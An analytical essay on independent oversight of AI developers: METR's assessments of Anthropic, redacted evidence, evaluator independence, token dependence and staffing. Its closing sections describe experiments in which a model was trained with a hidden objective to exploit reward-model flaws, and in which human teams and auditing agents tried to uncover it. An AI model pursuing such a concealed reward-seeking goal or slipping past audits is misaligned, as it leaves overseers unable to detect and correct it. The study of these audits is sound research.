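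In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed, with the fuller information, that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Both statements are compatible with the same estimate, but they leave readers with different impressions.

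An evaluator with less access can still find problems in a company's argument, but it may need other evidence to judge whether the conclusion is true. In May, METR reviewed the same section of the previous Risk Report, using the report and some extra non-public material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no", that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse, and that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR still agreed with the conclusion, but it relied on evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests, which showed that the model couldn't automate research in key fields.

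### A verdict without most of the evidence

The public learned much less from the eleven weeks than METR did. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could accelerate other AI developers.

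That reason is plausible, because a detailed account of why one company's research has sped up could help its competitors, and a faster race would worsen the risk under study. But the redactions also prevent outsiders from checking the conclusion. METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another careful reader might have reached a different conclusion.

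Cotra, one of the METR investigators in the Hugging Face case, had warned about this kind of result in September. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" safety claims, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague and there are no settled methods for testing them. Outside investigators should therefore work like scientists and publish as much of their evidence as they can. Other companies could then copy good safety practices, independent scientists could form their own views, and everyone could see which evaluators are competent.

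The third benefit matters most for budgets. If an evaluator publishes only "the risk is low", readers can't tell whether it spent its time well, or whether a friendlier or lazier evaluator would have written the same thing. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators published an appendix on their methods but not their prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the 91-page report can interpret the incident about as well as its authors can. The November assessment took several times as much work, but its readers can't interpret its findings as well as its authors can.

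More access can make an evaluator better informed but its public report harder to check. A possible compromise is to let a second independent team see the redacted evidence and publish whether it agrees. This would take more of evaluators' scarce time, but much less than repeating the whole study.

### Who pays, and who can say no

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. The post responds to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges objects that METR isn't independent, has too few people, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

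Gyges questions METR's independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. METR also has indirect financial links to Anthropic. It received $10 million from a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving, a major funder of nonprofit AI work whose own main funders are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

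METR's published work is decent evidence that it has acted independently of Anthropic so far. It rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, and in November it disagreed with the company about the warning threshold. The conflict of interest remains, however, and readers can't see which questions an evaluator decided not to ask.

Whether the staffing objection holds depends on what evaluators are asked to do. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Two and a half full-time people can study one question for eleven weeks and produce a useful estimate. But Amodei's proposal has evaluators verify that a company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its training processes as well as its finished models. Even if Anthropic had only 2,000 employees, a team of that size would have one evaluator for every 800 of them, which would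 allow spot checks but not full monitoring.

Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR and other independent evaluators feel "woefully under-resourced" for the scale and pace of AI development. They struggle to build benchmarks fast enough and to run all the assessments that companies and governments request. Money may no longer be the main shortage, at least at METR, which reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Hiring and training qualified people takes longer than raising the money.

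Tokens are a more direct form of dependence. METR refuses payment from AI companies for its assessments but says several of them have provided access and tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. Gyges points out that tokens are worth money and are the main thing these companies sell. *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI, a group that audits AI companies, also takes no cash from frontier developers or their executives but accepts credits from six companies. AVERI audited Google DeepMind without compensation.

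When a developer supplies an evaluator's tokens, their monetary value is probably less of a problem than the developer's control over how many there are, which limits how hard the evaluator can test. An evaluator with its own money can buy as much time as it likes on a public model, but it can't buy access to an unreleased one. Miles Brundage of AVERI has raised the idea of pooled industry funding for audits. That would weaken the financial tie to any one company, but the company would still control access to its unreleased models. A fixed token allowance, agreed before the test and published with the results, would at least let readers see whether the developer had provided too few.

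The last objection, that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes, is hard to answer without a law or a binding contract. A bank can't expel its supervisors, because they have legal powers. Publication rights give METR some protection, because it could tell the public if Anthropic expelled it, but public embarrassment is a much weaker sanction than those a regulator can impose.

### Experiments with a known answer

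In a real engagement, nobody knows every problem the model has, so nobody can tell how much an evaluator missed. Researchers can get around this by planting a problem in a model and asking others to find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those flaws. The model ended up doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things the researchers had never rewarded.

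Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing its objective or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams could examine the model's parameters and training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not discover the objective.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that access matters, but it had only four teams. If exactly one team was going to fail for reasons unrelated to access, such as skill or luck, there was a one in four chance that it would be the query-only team. The other three teams' successes are also weak evidence that their method is reliable, since a method that works only 37% of the time would still succeed in all three attempts 5% of the time.

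The experiment also changed two kinds of access at once. The training data included the documents about reward models' flaws, so a team that noticed odd behaviour could search the data for an explanation. A real model might pick up a bad objective without any text describing it, which would make the data less helpful. Every team had the same three days, so the result doesn't show whether the fourth team could have succeeded in three weeks. Testing this would be valuable because outside evaluators can often get extra time more easily than access to a model's parameters.

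Later work varied compute. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the investigation to an AI agent. Under fairly realistic conditions, the agent found the root of the problem in 13% of single investigations. The success rate rose to 42% when a "super-agent" combined findings from many separate investigations.

If each investigation has a 13% chance of success, at least one of four independent investigations succeeds 43% of the time (1 − 0.87⁴). Four runs could therefore have done as well as the super-agent if someone had been able to recognise the right answer. In an audit, though, nobody knows the right answer in advance. The super-agent had to choose among conflicting reports, and presumably lost some of the value of the extra runs in doing so. An evaluator with a larger compute budget should keep part of it for checking which findings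 are real.

Success rates like these can show how much a clean audit should lower the estimated chance that a model has a hidden objective. Suppose a developer puts that chance at 10% and the auditing agent never raises a false alarm. The chance falls only to 8.8% if one investigation finds nothing, and to 6.1% if the super-agent finds nothing. An audit that caught 95% of hidden objectives would lower it to about 0.6%, but only if real objectives are as easy to find as planted ones.
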